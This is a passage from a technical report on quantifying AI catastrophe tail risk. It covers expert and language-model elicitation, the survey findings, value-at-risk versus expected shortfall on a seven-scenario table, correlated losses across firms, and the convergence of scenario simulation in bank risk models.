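If an expert thinks 10 groups are most likely but there could be as few as 1 or as many as 100, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 100) ÷ 6 = 23.5. This is more than twice the most likely value, so multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough idea of the average.

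The simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Drawing every input from the same expert preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks at $1 million each, and another expects 100 at $10 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. If the simulation chose an expert separately for each input, it would also produce totals of $100 million, and the average would drop to about $303 million.

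Murray and colleagues chose PERT distributions because their fixed limits rule out impossible values. Those limits are a drawback for tail estimates, because the simulation can never draw a value above a quantity's fitted maximum, however many times it runs.

### Language models as estimators

Estimating one scenario takes human experts weeks or months, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), for the other eight. They gave it five roles, including a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with those of the nine experts.

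The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so if its estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, its expected loss would be 97% lower. In the full simulation, the experts' estimate of how much AI increases the risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

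The model's five roles also agreed with each other more than the nine experts did, perhaps because the roles were too similar. The experts' distributions had heavier tails when the imagined AI was more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The model's distributions didn't show this pattern, and the model sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI.

Ranges that are too narrow can reverse a result. In the simulation, 2025 AI lowered the expected loss in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the PERT example, narrowing the range from 1–100 to 5–20 cuts the mean from 23.5 to 10.8, while the most likely value stays at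 10.

Newer models may be better estimators. But anyone using one for tail losses should check its estimates of quantities and the width of its ranges, since close agreement on probabilities is little evidence that either is sound.

### What the final ranges describe

The nine experts' final estimates for the ransomware scenario were very skewed, and a few very large simulated results pulled the mean above at least three quarters of all results. Across the nine scenarios, the ranges almost always widened as AI became more capable. The numbers of attackers and attempts, the success rates and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on only one of them would not narrow the ranges much.

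Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They present the numbers as illustrations that may help with comparisons, such as judging which defences to strengthen first, and published them so that other experts could say exactly where they disagree.

Another reason not to take a tail figure from these results is that the ranges show uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much the loss varies from year to year. In the seven-scenario example, scenario 7 adds $0.9 billion to the expected annual loss. If experts thought its probability could be a third as high or three times as high, its contribution would range from $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion. But in any given year the scenario costs either nothing or $1 trillion, so $2.7 billion should not be read as the loss in a bad year.

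Murray and colleagues recognise that experts find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling the tail separately.

### How errors build up along a chain

The ransomware table gives one successful attack about every 12 years if every input is at its low value, and about 8,500 a year if every input is at its high value. These extremes deserve more weight if the errors in the inputs are likely to be in the same direction.

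Take a chain of five steps, and suppose that the estimate for each could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If all five errors lean the same way, the result is off by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. If they are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel out. The combined uncertainty then grows with the square root of the number of steps:

3^√5 ≈ 12

Suppose the probability of scenario 7, 0.0009, came from such a chain. With independent errors, the true value could be from about 0.00008 to 0.0105. At the lower end, the 99% VaR for the whole table would stay at $20 billion. At the upper end, scenario 7 alone would have a probability of more than 1%, and the 99% VaR would rise to $1 trillion. If all the errors were in the same direction, the probability could be as high as 22% a year or as low as one in 270,000. Most people would reject 22% as absurd, but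 nobody could rule out the lower figure from experience.

Real errors probably fall between these two cases. Experts who overestimate what AI can do are likely to overestimate its effect on every step. They may also underestimate the success rates for all the later steps if they forget that an attacker who has passed the first few obstacles is probably more skilled than average.

Splitting a scenario into steps therefore helps only if experts can judge the steps much better than the whole scenario. If they could estimate the scenario's overall probability to within a factor of 10, a five-step chain would improve on that only if each step were accurate to within a factor of about 2.8 with independent errors, or about 1.6 if all the errors were in the same direction.

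The methodology paper discusses a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 95% certain, its conclusion is only 77% certain. Murray and colleagues accept that this partly applies to their own method, but believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation still allow them to make overall claims with high confidence. That is too optimistic for rare catastrophes, because a simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result but can't correct ranges that are too narrow or errors the experts share.

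### A survey of 272 experts

Researchers can also skip the chain and ask experts directly about catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The survey covered 24 areas of AI risk, from disinformation to environmental harm. Experts rated only the areas they said they knew, so each area had between 34 and 163 experts. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy.

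The experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks, the average stayed above 10% in five areas and did not fall below 5% in any of the 24.

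These probabilities are much higher than those in the seven-scenario example. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. In the example, the chance of a loss above $100 billion is 0.39% a year, or 1.9% over five years.

But analysts can't copy the survey's figures directly into a scenario table. The "catastrophic" level runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so it does not distinguish between scenario 6, at $200 billion, and scenario 7. The next level down stops at $10 billion, so scenarios 4 and 5, at $20 billion and $50 billion, fall between the two levels. Each level also covers several kinds of harm, so an expert who was worried about the concentration of power may have been thinking of dictatorship rather than a financial loss.

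The areas also overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that a biological weapon designed with the help of AI plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Another area, competition between AI developers, is a possible cause of disasters rather than a disaster. Kaplan and Garrick's triplets require separate events, so that an analyst can count each one once.

Overlap makes a big difference to the total. Suppose that 18 areas each have exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is:

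1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the catastrophes always happen together, perhaps because the 18 scenarios describe the same event, the chance of at least one is only 10%. They cannot all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to 180%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe from the separate figures. An analyst who wants that overall probability has to model how the scenarios depend on each other.

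The survey is reasonable evidence that many specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in the tens of percent. A team whose scenarios add up to 1.9% should be able to explain why it disagrees. But the number of participants does not make their beliefs accurate. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it does not account for a mistake that most of them share.

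### Calibration on very small probabilities

An expert is well calibrated if about 10% of the events they call 10% likely happen. This is hard to check for very rare events. Suppose experts have given each of 1,000 independent events a probability of one in 1,000. If they are right, one event should happen on average, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If the true probability is twice as high, there is still a 14% chance that none will. Even 1,000 forecasts could not reliably reveal an error of a factor of two, and few experts have made close to that many forecasts of such rare events.

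The existing evidence mostly compares one group's opinions with another's. According to Saeri and colleagues, research on long-range forecasting has found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Their own panelists volunteered, so they may be unusually worried about AI risk, and they rated only the areas they knew best. Saeri and colleagues therefore accept that their panel may be less well calibrated than forecasters, but they needed specialists to tell 24 technical risks apart.

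Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a disaster that kills 800 million people rather than 1 million. The different thresholds make it hard to say how much of the gap is real disagreement. The superforecasters may also be wrong, because a good record on ordinary questions does not prove that someone can tell a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

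Rounding can add error when experts assign probabilities in whole points out of 100. Scenario 7 has a probability of about 0.45% over five years, so an expert has to give it either zero points, which treats it as impossible, or one, which more than doubles its probability.

A scenario's estimated probability also depends on how the experts' answers are averaged. Suppose nine experts give a scenario a probability of 0.1% and a tenth expert gives it 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 1.09%, almost entirely because of the tenth expert. The mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right, and the median makes sense if the tenth probably misread the question. Saeri and colleagues report means. For rare scenarios, analysts should also publish the individual answers, so that readers can see whether a tail-loss estimate depends on one or two of them.

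### Why each scenario needs a range of losses

The same event can cost very different amounts depending on when it happens and how quickly people respond. Ransomware shows how wide the range can be. According to figures Murray and colleagues collected for the cyber study, LockBit attackers took about $91 million from some 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, or about $53,000 per attack. But LockBit also made five of the ten largest ransom demands then known, which ran to tens of millions of dollars.

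Giving a scenario a single average loss can hide the chance of a much larger one. In the seven-scenario example, scenario 5 has an annual probability of 0.005 and a loss of $50 billion. Suppose the loss is actually $10 billion in 60% of cases, $50 billion in 30% and $290 billion in 10%. The average is still $50 billion, so the expected annual loss doesn't change, and the 99% VaR stays at $20 billion. But the annual chance of losing more than $200 billion rises by more than half, from 0.0009 to 0.0014.

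When a scenario has never happened, analysts can sometimes borrow a "lookalike" distribution, a record of losses from a comparable process. In one of the SaferAI scenarios, attackers disconnect about 30 substations and cut off power to about a million customers. A storm can cause a similar blackout, and a closed factory or spoiled food costs about the same whatever the cause. Losses from past blackouts are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating losses from the attack.

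Analysts should borrow loss figures from past events only when damage and recovery work in much the same way in both cases, and they need to adjust for the differences. Unlike a storm, an attacker can wait for the coldest week of the year, strike again during repairs, or choose equipment that takes months to replace. The records may also be out of date. For example, police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, and the average payment to its crews that year was only about $30,000.

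An analyst can take the spread of losses from past events without taking their size. Suppose the costliest tenth of past blackouts cost at least five times as much as the median one. An analyst who treats the $200 billion in scenario 6 as a median could then assign a tenth of its probability, or 0.0003, to losses of $1 trillion or more. This would raise the annual chance of a loss that large from 0.0009 to 0.0012. But it assumes that blackouts far larger than any on record would have the same spread as ordinary ones. The analyst should try several sets of records and report how much the tail figure changes.

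Past events with losses similar to a scenario's usually don't help estimate how often the scenario will occur. Storm records can be used to estimate the cost of a long blackout, but not how many attackers are trying to cause one or how often AI will help them succeed.

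## Combining the scenarios into a tail estimate

Once every scenario has a probability and a loss, the analyst can calculate a tail figure with arithmetic alone. The result depends on the tail measure chosen and on whether a single failure can cause several of the losses in the same year.

### From the table to two tail figures

For each loss, the fourth column of the seven-scenario table adds up the probabilities of all larger losses. Plotting these sums against the loss gives the exceedance curve. On this curve, annual losses exceed $50 billion about once in 256 years, $20 billion once in 112 years and $10 billion once in 53 years.

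The 99% VaR is the amount at which this curve first falls to 1% or less. The curve stays at 1.89% from $10 billion to just under $20 billion, then drops to 0.89% at $20 billion, so the 99% VaR is $20 billion.

Expected shortfall takes one more step. The analyst fills up exactly 1% of probability, beginning with the worst scenario, and averages the losses in it. Scenarios 7, 6 and 5 use up 0.0089, so the last 0.0011 has to come from scenario 4:

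| Scenario | Loss ($ billion) | Probability inside the worst 1% | Probability × loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 200 | 0.0030 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0050 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.0011 | 0.022 |
| Total | | 0.0100 | 1.772 |

Dividing 1.772 by 0.01 gives an expected shortfall of about $177 billion, nearly nine times the VaR. As a formula, with L for the year's loss:

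expected shortfall = [Σ pᵢxᵢ over all losses above the VaR + (0.01 − P(L > VaR)) × VaR] ÷ 0.01

The scenario 4 row is easy to get wrong. Averaging only the losses above the VaR gives $197 billion, and averaging all losses at or above it gives $103 billion. The three methods agree for a continuous loss distribution, but Acerbi and Tasche (2002) showed in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the results can differ when the distribution has steps. They recommend the version that counts part of a scenario's probability. Anyone comparing expected shortfalls from two teams should check that both used that version.

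### Why value-at-risk jumps

Suppose the experts raise the annual probability of scenario 5, the $50 billion loss, from 0.005 to 0.0065. The chance of losing more than $20 billion rises from 0.89% to 1.04%. Because that chance is now above 1%, the 99% VaR jumps from $20 billion to $50 billion. Expected shortfall rises from $177 billion to about $180 billion.

A quantile of a finite list of losses is always one of the listed losses, and this list has none between $20 billion and $50 billion, so the VaR could not take a value between them. Scenario 5's probability can rise to 0.0061 without changing the VaR, but any further increase raises the VaR from $20 billion to $50 billion. A longer list has smaller gaps, although experiments in finance show that the estimate improves slowly and irregularly as scenarios are added.

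An increase of 0.0015 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the experts' estimates. The steps are even larger further into the tail. The 99.9% VaR in the table is $200 billion, but it would be $1 trillion if scenario 7 had a probability of 0.0011 instead of 0.0009.

Changing the confidence level can have the same effect. The VaR is $20 billion at 99.1% and $50 billion at 99.2%, while expected shortfall rises only from $195 billion to $213 billion. Acerbi and Tasche proved that expected shortfall changes continuously with the confidence level for any loss distribution. The shortcut versions don't have this property. When scenario 5's probability rises to 0.0065, the average of all losses above the VaR jumps from $197 billion to $385 billion.

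In one case, the VaR estimate would never converge, however many years were simulated. If scenario 5 had a probability of exactly 0.0061, the chance of losing more than $20 billion would be exactly 1%. By chance, losses would exceed $20 billion in slightly more or slightly fewer than 1% of simulated years. Acerbi and Tasche explain that the estimate would therefore keep switching between two values, here $20 billion and $50 billion, as more years were simulated. The average of the worst 1% of simulated years would still converge.

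### What expected shortfall depends on

Expected shortfall is smoother because it averages over the whole tail, but most of that average comes from the two scenarios that experts know least about. Scenario 7 contributes $90 billion of the $177 billion, and scenario 6 contributes $60 billion.

The table below shows how both measures respond to changes in scenario 7 alone:

| Change to scenario 7 | 99% VaR ($ billion) | Expected shortfall ($ billion) |
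|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 177 |
| Left off the list | 20 | 89 |
| A third of the probability | 20 | 118 |
| Three times the probability | 50 | 352 |
| Twice the loss | 20 | 267 |

An analyst who knows scenario 7's probability only to within a factor of three can therefore put expected shortfall anywhere from $118 billion to $352 billion. Adding a $5,000 billion scenario would raise expected shortfall further, even if that scenario's probability were very low.

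*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) likewise found expected shortfall less robust than VaR estimated from historical data. For a scenario set, this stability is partly misleading, because the VaR is the same with and without scenario 7, which matters to anyone who has to pay for the worst years.

### Which measure is easier to estimate

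Researchers in finance have compared the two measures on actual and simulated market losses. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, drew 20 million random samples from a distribution whose true VaR and expected shortfall they knew. They estimated both measures from each sample and divided the estimates by the true values. The results depend on the tail index, a number that describes how fast the probability falls as losses get larger. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 2.5, 99% of the estimates fell within these ranges, where 1 is the correct answer:

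| Length of daily record | 99% VaR | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 0.61–2.46 | 0.42–3.42 |
| 4 years | 0.74–1.51 | 0.59–2.27 |
| 50 years | 0.91–1.11 | 0.84–1.31 |

With 300 days of data, the worst 1% is three days, so one extreme loss can dominate their average. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, found that estimating expected shortfall takes a larger sample than estimating value-at-risk with the same accuracy.

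Danielsson and Zhou derived a formula for the gap in large samples. If a is the tail index, then the variance of the expected shortfall estimate, relative to that of the VaR estimate, is:

2(a − 1) ÷ (a − 2)

Both variances are for estimates divided by their true values. The ratio is about 2.7 for an index of 5 and 6 for an index of 2.5. The formula only works for an index above 2, and AI catastrophes may well have a heavier tail than that. *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) puts the index for non-life insurance portfolios at around 1. Below 1, the average loss is infinite and expected shortfall doesn't exist, though a finite list of scenarios will still produce a number for it.

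Some evidence favours expected shortfall over VaR. When Danielsson and Zhou resampled actual US stock returns, expected shortfall was less precise than VaR with 1,000 or 5,000 days of data, but slightly more precise with 300. Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, compared the two measures used in bank regulation, 99% VaR and expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. With 250 independent observations, expected shortfall usually had the smaller typical error, and the main exception was one of the heaviest-tailed distributions they tried. Averaging over 2.5% instead of 1% helps because it uses more observations.

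Aichele and colleagues found a bigger problem when observations overlapped. Banks often calculate ten-day losses for every possible starting day, so consecutive figures share nine of their ten days. For normally distributed losses, 250 such figures were only about as informative as 57 independent ones. Across the distributions they tested, overlap made expected shortfall estimates too low by roughly 4% to 21%. A scenario team can make a similar mistake if it treats ten versions of the same cyberattack as ten independent observations about the tail.

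These error ranges do not transfer directly to AI scenarios. A bank has hundreds of daily losses to work from, while the probabilities in a scenario table come mostly from judgement, so no formula gives their sampling error. But the ranges are wide because an estimate of expected shortfall is only as reliable as the information about the very largest losses, and that is also true for AI scenarios.

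One shortcut from finance also fails on a short list of scenarios. In an earlier version of their paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2016) showed that, far into a heavy tail with tail index a, expected shortfall is about a ÷ (a − 1) times the VaR. They suggested that users who need expected shortfall could multiply the VaR by a constant. In the seven-scenario table the ratio is 8.9, which implies a tail index of 1.13. After the small change to scenario 5, the ratio is 3.6 and the implied index is 1.38. The tail has hardly changed, so the ratio mostly reflects where the VaR happens to fall.

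### Which measure to report

A company that wants enough in reserve to survive 99 years out of 100 needs the VaR. A government that has promised to pay whatever the reserve does not cover needs to know about the losses beyond it. The difference between the two measures gives the average cost of that promise:

(177.2 − 20) × 0.01 ≈ $1.57 billion a year

For a law with a fixed threshold, such as California's SB 53, neither measure is needed, because the exceedance curve gives the probability directly.

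VaR is a poor choice when several teams estimate parts of the risk and someone adds up the results. Suppose four teams each take one of scenarios 4 to 7. No scenario has more than a 1% chance, so every team reports a 99% VaR of zero, yet the four scenarios together have a VaR of $20 billion. The teams' expected shortfalls would be $20 billion, $25 billion, $60 billion and $90 billion, which add up to $195 billion, more than the combined expected shortfall of $177 billion. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the expected shortfall of a combined risk is never more than the sum of its parts, and illustrated the failure of VaR with two bonds that never default together.

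Daníelsson and colleagues defend VaR on this point. They proved that, far enough into the tail, the VaR of the total does not exceed the sum of the separate VaRs for a broad class of heavy-tailed losses with a finite average. In their simulations the rule still failed when they estimated VaR from a few extreme observations, a problem they call "tail coarseness". A seven-row table is very coarse, so their proof is little reassurance here.

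VaR is easier to check against events, since an analyst only has to count how often losses exceed it. It is also easier to manipulate, as Danielsson and Zhou acknowledge. Someone who wanted a low VaR from the seven-scenario table could argue that scenario 5 has a probability of 0.006, which sounds reasonable and keeps the VaR at $20 billion.

Analysts can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the whole exceedance curve along with both measures. They should also say how much each scenario contributes to expected shortfall and how close the VaR is to its next jump.

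### More than one event a year

The calculation so far assumes that at most one scenario happens in any year. If all seven can instead happen independently, each at most once a year, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 1.1%, and nearly half of that comes from scenarios 1 and 2, the smallest. The 99% VaR rises from $20 billion to $21 billion because scenario 4 can now coincide with scenario 1. Expected shortfall rises by about $1 billion. The original assumption would therefore make little difference if the events really were independent.

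Independence is hard to defend for AI, because so many companies depend on the same few suppliers. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, list several failures that could spread to many firms at once:

- an outage at a company that provides a foundation model;
- a flawed version of a model that many other companies have built into their products;
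- a contaminated source of data that several systems share;
- a weakness in a code library that AI coding tools have made ubiquitous.

The insurer Allianz Commercial also describes losses that AI worsens but doesn't cause, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). If a company has handed a process over to AI and kept no workable fallback, any interruption lasts longer and costs more. An ordinary power cut could then be expensive for thousands of firms at once, even if no AI system malfunctioned.

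The number of simultaneous claims matters more to insurers than the size of any single claim. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company.

### Modelling a shared cause

The simplest method is to give the shared cause its own row in the table. Suppose that ten industries each have a 1% annual chance of an AI failure that costs $20 billion, the same figures as scenario 4. The expected loss is $2 billion a year however the failures are related, but the tail is very different:

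| How the failures are related | 99% VaR ($ billion) | Expected shortfall, worst 1% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20 | 29 |
| A shared cause with a probability of 0.5% hits all ten, and the rest of the risk is independent | 20 | 112 |
| All ten always fail together | 0 | 200 |

In the middle row, half of each industry's risk comes from the shared cause. Expected shortfall is almost four times as high as with independent failures, but the VaR is the same. In the last row, the VaR falls to zero because the chance of any loss is exactly 1%. If that chance were 1.01%, the VaR would be $200 billion.

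Judged by VaR alone, relying on a single supplier could appear to make the world safer. Expected shortfall is the better guide here, but it is still imperfect. In simulations of markets under stress, *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk (3)* found that both measures may fail to capture the tendency of extreme losses to occur together, though expected shortfall is less prone to this problem.

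When one event can trigger another, conditional probabilities are more natural. Suppose two events each have a 1% chance of happening in a year. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years. If the first raises the chance of the second to 30%, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%, or about once in 333 years. Assuming independence would therefore understate the chance of both by a factor of 30.

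Analysts have to be careful not to count a triggered event twice. Suppose scenario 6 has a 30% chance of escalating into scenario 7. The probability of that escalation is 0.003 × 0.3 = 0.0009, which equals scenario 7's entire probability in the table. If the experts included this escalation when they chose 0.0009, scenario 7 happens only with scenario 6, and expected shortfall barely changes, from $177 billion to $179 billion. But if they considered only attacks that scenario 6 didn't trigger, the escalation doubles scenario 7's total probability and raises expected shortfall to $267 billion. The experts therefore need to specify whether their estimate for scenario 7 includes escalation from scenario 6.

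A third approach suits losses that vary continuously and tend to rise and fall together. Daníelsson and colleagues use a standard model from finance in which each asset's return is:

Xᵢ = βᵢR + εᵢ

R is a factor that affects every asset, βᵢ is how strongly asset i responds to it, and εᵢ is whatever affects that asset alone. In an AI version, R could be the severity of a failure in a foundation model and βᵢ a company's dependence on that model. If R has a heavy tail, the worst years will mostly be those in which R is large, and many companies will lose money at the same time.

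A more general method uses a copula, a function that describes how several quantities move together, separately from how each one behaves by itself. An analyst can therefore choose a loss distribution for each event first and decide how the losses are related afterwards. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes how to simulate total losses with a copula. The computer draws a set of related numbers between 0 and 1, one for each event. It converts each number into a loss, so that 0.99 becomes the amount that the event's loss exceeds only 1% of the time, and then adds up the losses. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of total losses.

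The choice of copula strongly affects the tail. Under a Gaussian copula, the most familiar type, with a correlation of 0.5, if one 1% event occurs, the chance of another is about 13%. For two 0.1% events, that chance drops to about 5%, and it approaches zero as the events get rarer. Under a t-copula with the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, the chance levels off at around 31%. The two copulas can look similar in ordinary years, so an analyst with no record of catastrophes has little basis for choosing between them.

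Perrier tried the method on an invented warehouse business that forecasts demand, picks items and delivers them. Using a Gaussian copula, he compared a version without AI to one that used AI at all three stages, assuming that AI usually performs better but occasionally fails badly. With AI, the 95% VaR fell from 42.8 to 30.6, but expected shortfall over the worst 5% rose from 50.5 to 63.1, so whether AI made the business safer or riskier depends on the measure used.

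Perrier then modelled the same three stages as a Markov chain, in which each stage is working, partly failing or badly failing, and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current one. This time AI raised both measures, increasing the VaR from 91.4 to 166.6. The two simulations measured losses differently, so only the directions of the changes are comparable. Because he made up the inputs, the results are not evidence about real warehouses, but they show that how an analyst models dependence can determine whether AI appears to raise or lower the VaR.

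### Estimates of correlated losses

There are few real figures to put into such models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers simultaneous losses from a widely used AI model difficult to estimate with existing approaches, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance, according to its summary.

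The closest thing to an observed tail loss is an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. Industry estimates put the losses at $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. These losses are about the size of scenario 3, and Munich Re cited the outage as evidence of the risk from shared providers. IT-Online reports that the AI-related claims Allianz is tracking could cost the whole insurance industry around $100 million. A tail estimate based only on those claims would use losses at least 50 times smaller than those from the outage.

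A report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, gives a much larger estimate. It says an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage and trillions of dollars in wider economic costs, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The estimate of the wider cost assumes that insurers withdraw cover, businesses become warier of AI and investors move their money elsewhere. In the seven-scenario example, the direct damage would fall between scenarios 5 and 6, but the wider cost would exceed the loss in scenario 7.

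Some people in the insurance industry call such warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. The $100 billion loss also has no probability attached, so it cannot go straight into a table. But the gap between the two figures is a good reason to consider carefully what a scenario's loss should include. Each of the three reactions has its own probability, and one probably makes the others more likely. An analyst could model them as a chain of conditional probabilities instead of treating the trillions as a single outcome.

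Better data on how companies depend on AI models would improve the tail estimate more than a better copula. Laux and colleagues point out that an insurer scanning a company from outside can tell that it uses Claude, but can't easily tell what for. An outage would hardly affect a firm that uses the model to draft emails, but it might force a firm that uses it to approve payments to stop trading. Questionnaires can fill in some of this, but the answers soon go out of date, so Laux and colleagues recommend more frequent monitoring from inside the company, with its consent. Without that information, an analyst has to guess how much of the risk is shared, and should therefore calculate the tail under several assumptions, as in the ten-industry example, where making half the risk shared raised expected shortfall from $29 billion to $112 billion.

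## Why finer scenario sets converge slowly and irregularly

With the seven scenarios in the worked example, the 99% VaR can be $20 billion or $50 billion but nothing in between. Adding scenarios can improve the estimate, but not reliably. In the 1990s, some banks began to calculate VaR from fixed sets of market scenarios, and an economist at a US bank regulator then tested how quickly the estimates improved as the sets became finer. They approached the correct figure slowly and irregularly, and a finer set sometimes gave a worse estimate than a coarse one.

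### How scenario simulation works

A bank that calculates VaR by ordinary Monte Carlo simulation draws a random set of future interest and exchange rates, works out what all its contracts would then be worth, and repeats this thousands of times. Drawing the numbers is quick, but valuing a large portfolio of complicated contracts is slow. Jamshidian and Zhu (1997), in *Scenario Simulation*, proposed valuing the portfolio in a limited number of scenarios beforehand and then sampling from the stored results. Their method, which they developed at the financial firm Sakura Global Capital, has five steps:

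1. Reduce the number of risk factors. If 12 interest rates describe a country's market and each can take three values, there are 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. But the rates tend to move together, and three underlying factors (roughly a shift, a tilt and a bend in the whole set of rates) explain about 93% to 95% of the variation.
2. Replace each factor's continuous range with a few states, such as seven for the first factor, five for the second and three for the third.
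3. Value the portfolio once in each of the 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 combinations, which are the scenarios, and store the results.
4. Draw random values for the factors, move each one to the state that covers it, and look up the stored value for that combination.
5. Repeat step 4 as often as a million times, sort the results and read off the VaR.

The states come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of heads in m coin tosses. A factor has m + 1 states, numbered from i = 0 to m:

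probability of state i = m! ÷ (i! × (m − i)! × 2ᵐ)

position of state i = (2i − m) ÷ √m

The position is in standard deviations from the average, so five states lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/16. To assign random draws to these states, the computer cuts the normal curve at −1.53, −0.49, 0.49 and 1.53, so that each piece has the same probability as its state. Any draw above 1.53 becomes 2, whether it was 1.6 or 4.

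Jamshidian and Zhu needed only 525 valuations for a portfolio of five interest-rate contracts in five currencies, and they could then draw four million samples in three minutes on a workstation of the time.

Jamshidian and Zhu also proved that the method converges. As m grows, the binomial distribution approaches the normal distribution, and the pieces of the normal curve become narrower. The cuts on either side of any given draw move closer to it, and so does the state that replaces it. With enough states, the replacement for every draw is as close to the original value as desired, even with several correlated factors. The proof does not establish how fast the method converges, and Jamshidian and Zhu called the right number of scenarios "an empirical issue".

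Jamshidian and Zhu compared 105 scenarios with ordinary Monte Carlo simulation for five contracts, and the averages and standard deviations of the future values differed by no more than about 2%. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the VaR, though people have sometimes read it that way. They reported VaR for three contracts, and for two of them it was also within 2%. For the third, a dollar interest-rate swap, it was 5.5% too low at the 97.5% level and 3.9% too high at the 99% level. The Monte Carlo benchmark used 20,000 draws, so its sampling error was probably around 1%, too small to account for either gap.

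Jamshidian and Zhu also checked whether the results were stable as the number of draws rose from one million to four million. The first percentile of the five-currency portfolio changed by less than 0.5%. But all the draws came from the same 105 scenarios per currency, so the check could only detect sampling error.

### Abken's test

Abken (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Value at Risk by Scenario Simulation*, put the method through a harder test. He worked for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. Jamshidian and Zhu had mostly used long-term contracts that respond smoothly to interest rates, and he wanted to see what happened with portfolios of options, whose value can change sharply. He built four portfolios, each spread equally over dollars, German marks, Swiss francs and British pounds:

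- swaps, which exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones over ten years;
- caps and floors, six-year sets of options that pay out when interest rates rise above or fall below a set level;
- caplets and floorlets, similar options lasting only three months;
- swaptions, six-month options to enter into a nine-year swap.

The value of the swaps moved almost in proportion to interest rates. The other three portfolios combined purchased options with sold ones, so a large move in rates in either direction caused a loss.

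Abken measured how the risk factors moved in each year from 1994 to 1998, which gave him 20 cases. For each case he calculated the VaR with a coarse set of 7 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 315 scenarios per currency and a fine set of 11 × 7 × 5 × 5 = 1,925. He ran each calculation 20 times, with 10,000 draws per run, and averaged the results. The benchmark was a Monte Carlo simulation that used the same factors but left them continuous. It revalued the whole portfolio at each of 1,000 draws and was also run 20 times. Because both methods used the same factors, the differences came from the discrete states, not from omitted factors.

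The table gives the error in the 99% VaR, as a percentage of the benchmark, first for the coarse set and then for the fine one:

| Year | Caps and floors | Caplets and floorlets | Swaps | Swaptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | −5.8, +9.1 | −10.3, −6.8 | −6.1, −3.3 | −10.7, −8.3 |
| 1995 | −21.9, +2.1 | −12.4, −8.2 | −6.2, −2.4 | −11.2, −8.0 |
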